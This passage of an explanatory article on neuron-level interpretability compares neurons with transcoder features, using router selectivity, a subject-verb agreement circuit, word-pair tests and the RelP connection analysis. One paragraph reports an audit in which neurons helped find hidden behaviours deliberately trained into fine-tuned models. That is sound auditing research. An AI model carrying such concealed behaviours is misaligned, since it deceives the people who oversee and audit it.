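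The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. In two mixture-of-experts models, the strongest activations of an expert's neurons fell on few distinct tokens. Neurons looked almost as selective when inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, so much of the selectivity came from sorting the tokens beforehand. inneratom-ai did not check this in Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

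The agreement circuit's 200 neurons and the loss test's 286,000 are consistent because they meet different requirements. The circuit only has to separate singular from plural in sentences of a fixed form, and every other neuron keeps its average activation. The loss test sets the other neurons to zero, and the model must still predict all kinds of text almost as well as before. Explaining one behaviour may therefore take few neurons even in a large model, but explaining everything the model does on a single token takes more neurons as models grow.

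### Weak activations and word pairs

Most of the evidence for interpretable neurons concerns strong activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski gave a language model ten passages that activate one unit and ten that activate another, then asked which unit a new passage activated. The model did about as well with neurons as with transcoder features when the passages were those that activated each unit most strongly, but noticeably worse with neurons when the passages came from the whole range of activations.

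A prompt about the Russian word for "red" shows how neurons' weaker or broader meanings can matter. Three neurons in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B are active on the word, and none of them represents only "red". One also responds to "transparent", one to colours in general, and one to similar-sounding words such as "ted" and "teddy". "Red" is what the three have in common. A transcoder had features whose strongest examples were all the word "red". A weighted sum of four neurons' output vectors, with the largest weights on the first two neurons described above, had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with one such feature's decoder vector, compared with 0.73 for the best single neuron. The transcoder represents as a single "red" feature a combination that a neuron circuit would show as several ambiguous nodes.

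Many specific concepts also have no single neuron that cleanly represents them. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B. For each pair, they found the neuron and the transcoder feature that best distinguished it from text containing only one of the two words. They then checked whether the passage that activated each one most strongly contained the pair. It did for 75.6% of the transcoder features and none of the neurons.

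Small groups of neurons still contain information about whether a word pair is present. In the first layer, a classifier that used one neuron ranked a passage with the pair above one without it 89% of the time, and one that used eight neurons did so 99% of the time. The transcoder's advantage also depends on how it was trained. For Qwen 3 4B, the share of matching passages was 21.7% with one training method and 2.6% with another. Word pairs may be an unusually hard case for neurons, since there are far more pairs than neurons. In all eight models tested, the best single neuron did at least as well as the best transcoder feature on average across 113 other classification tasks.

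### Dependence on the text

A neuron's description depends on the text researchers used to study it. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) accepts much of Goodfire's evidence but points out that a main purpose of interpretability is to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour. Such behaviour may occur on prompts unlike those in the dataset, where a neuron could have a role that no one has observed.

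As with linear surrogates, average loss can rise only slightly even when the model makes serious errors on rare text, where the activations that Goodfire set to zero could matter most. Goodfire's third test is somewhat reassuring, because a description that helps a language model write text outside the range of the corpus has captured more than a list of examples. But the test also shows that even 10 billion tokens do not contain the most extreme inputs for these neurons.

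Shone and Dunlap report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. This is closer to the situation testingthewaters has in mind, although researchers had deliberately trained those behaviours into the models. The audit also relied on comparing each neuron with the same neuron before fine-tuning, and there is no such baseline when a behaviour comes from the original training.

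### Connections between neurons

Interpretable neurons would reduce the representational obstacle, but the algebraic obstacle remains. It now affects the connections between neurons.

Suppose neuron A is in an earlier layer than the gated neuron B. If we ignore normalization and attention, A's activation changes B's gate reading and B's linear reading, each by a fixed weight times that activation. The weights are the same for every prompt, but the effect on B's activation varies. For example, suppose A raises B's gate reading from 1 to 2 and doesn't change the linear reading. If the linear reading is 3, B's activation rises from 2.19 to 5.28. If it is −3, B's activation falls from −2.19 to −5.28. The same connection can therefore raise or lower B's activation, depending on what other components have written to the residual stream.

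Arora and colleagues therefore use RelP to calculate each connection's strength separately for every prompt. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons for subject-verb agreement, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 80%. The test removed a neuron only when it had lost all its incoming or all its outgoing connections, so it mainly checked which neurons mattered, not whether each connection was right. A person can read a list of 200 neurons, but even those could have nearly 20,000 connections among them, with strengths that change from one sentence to the next.
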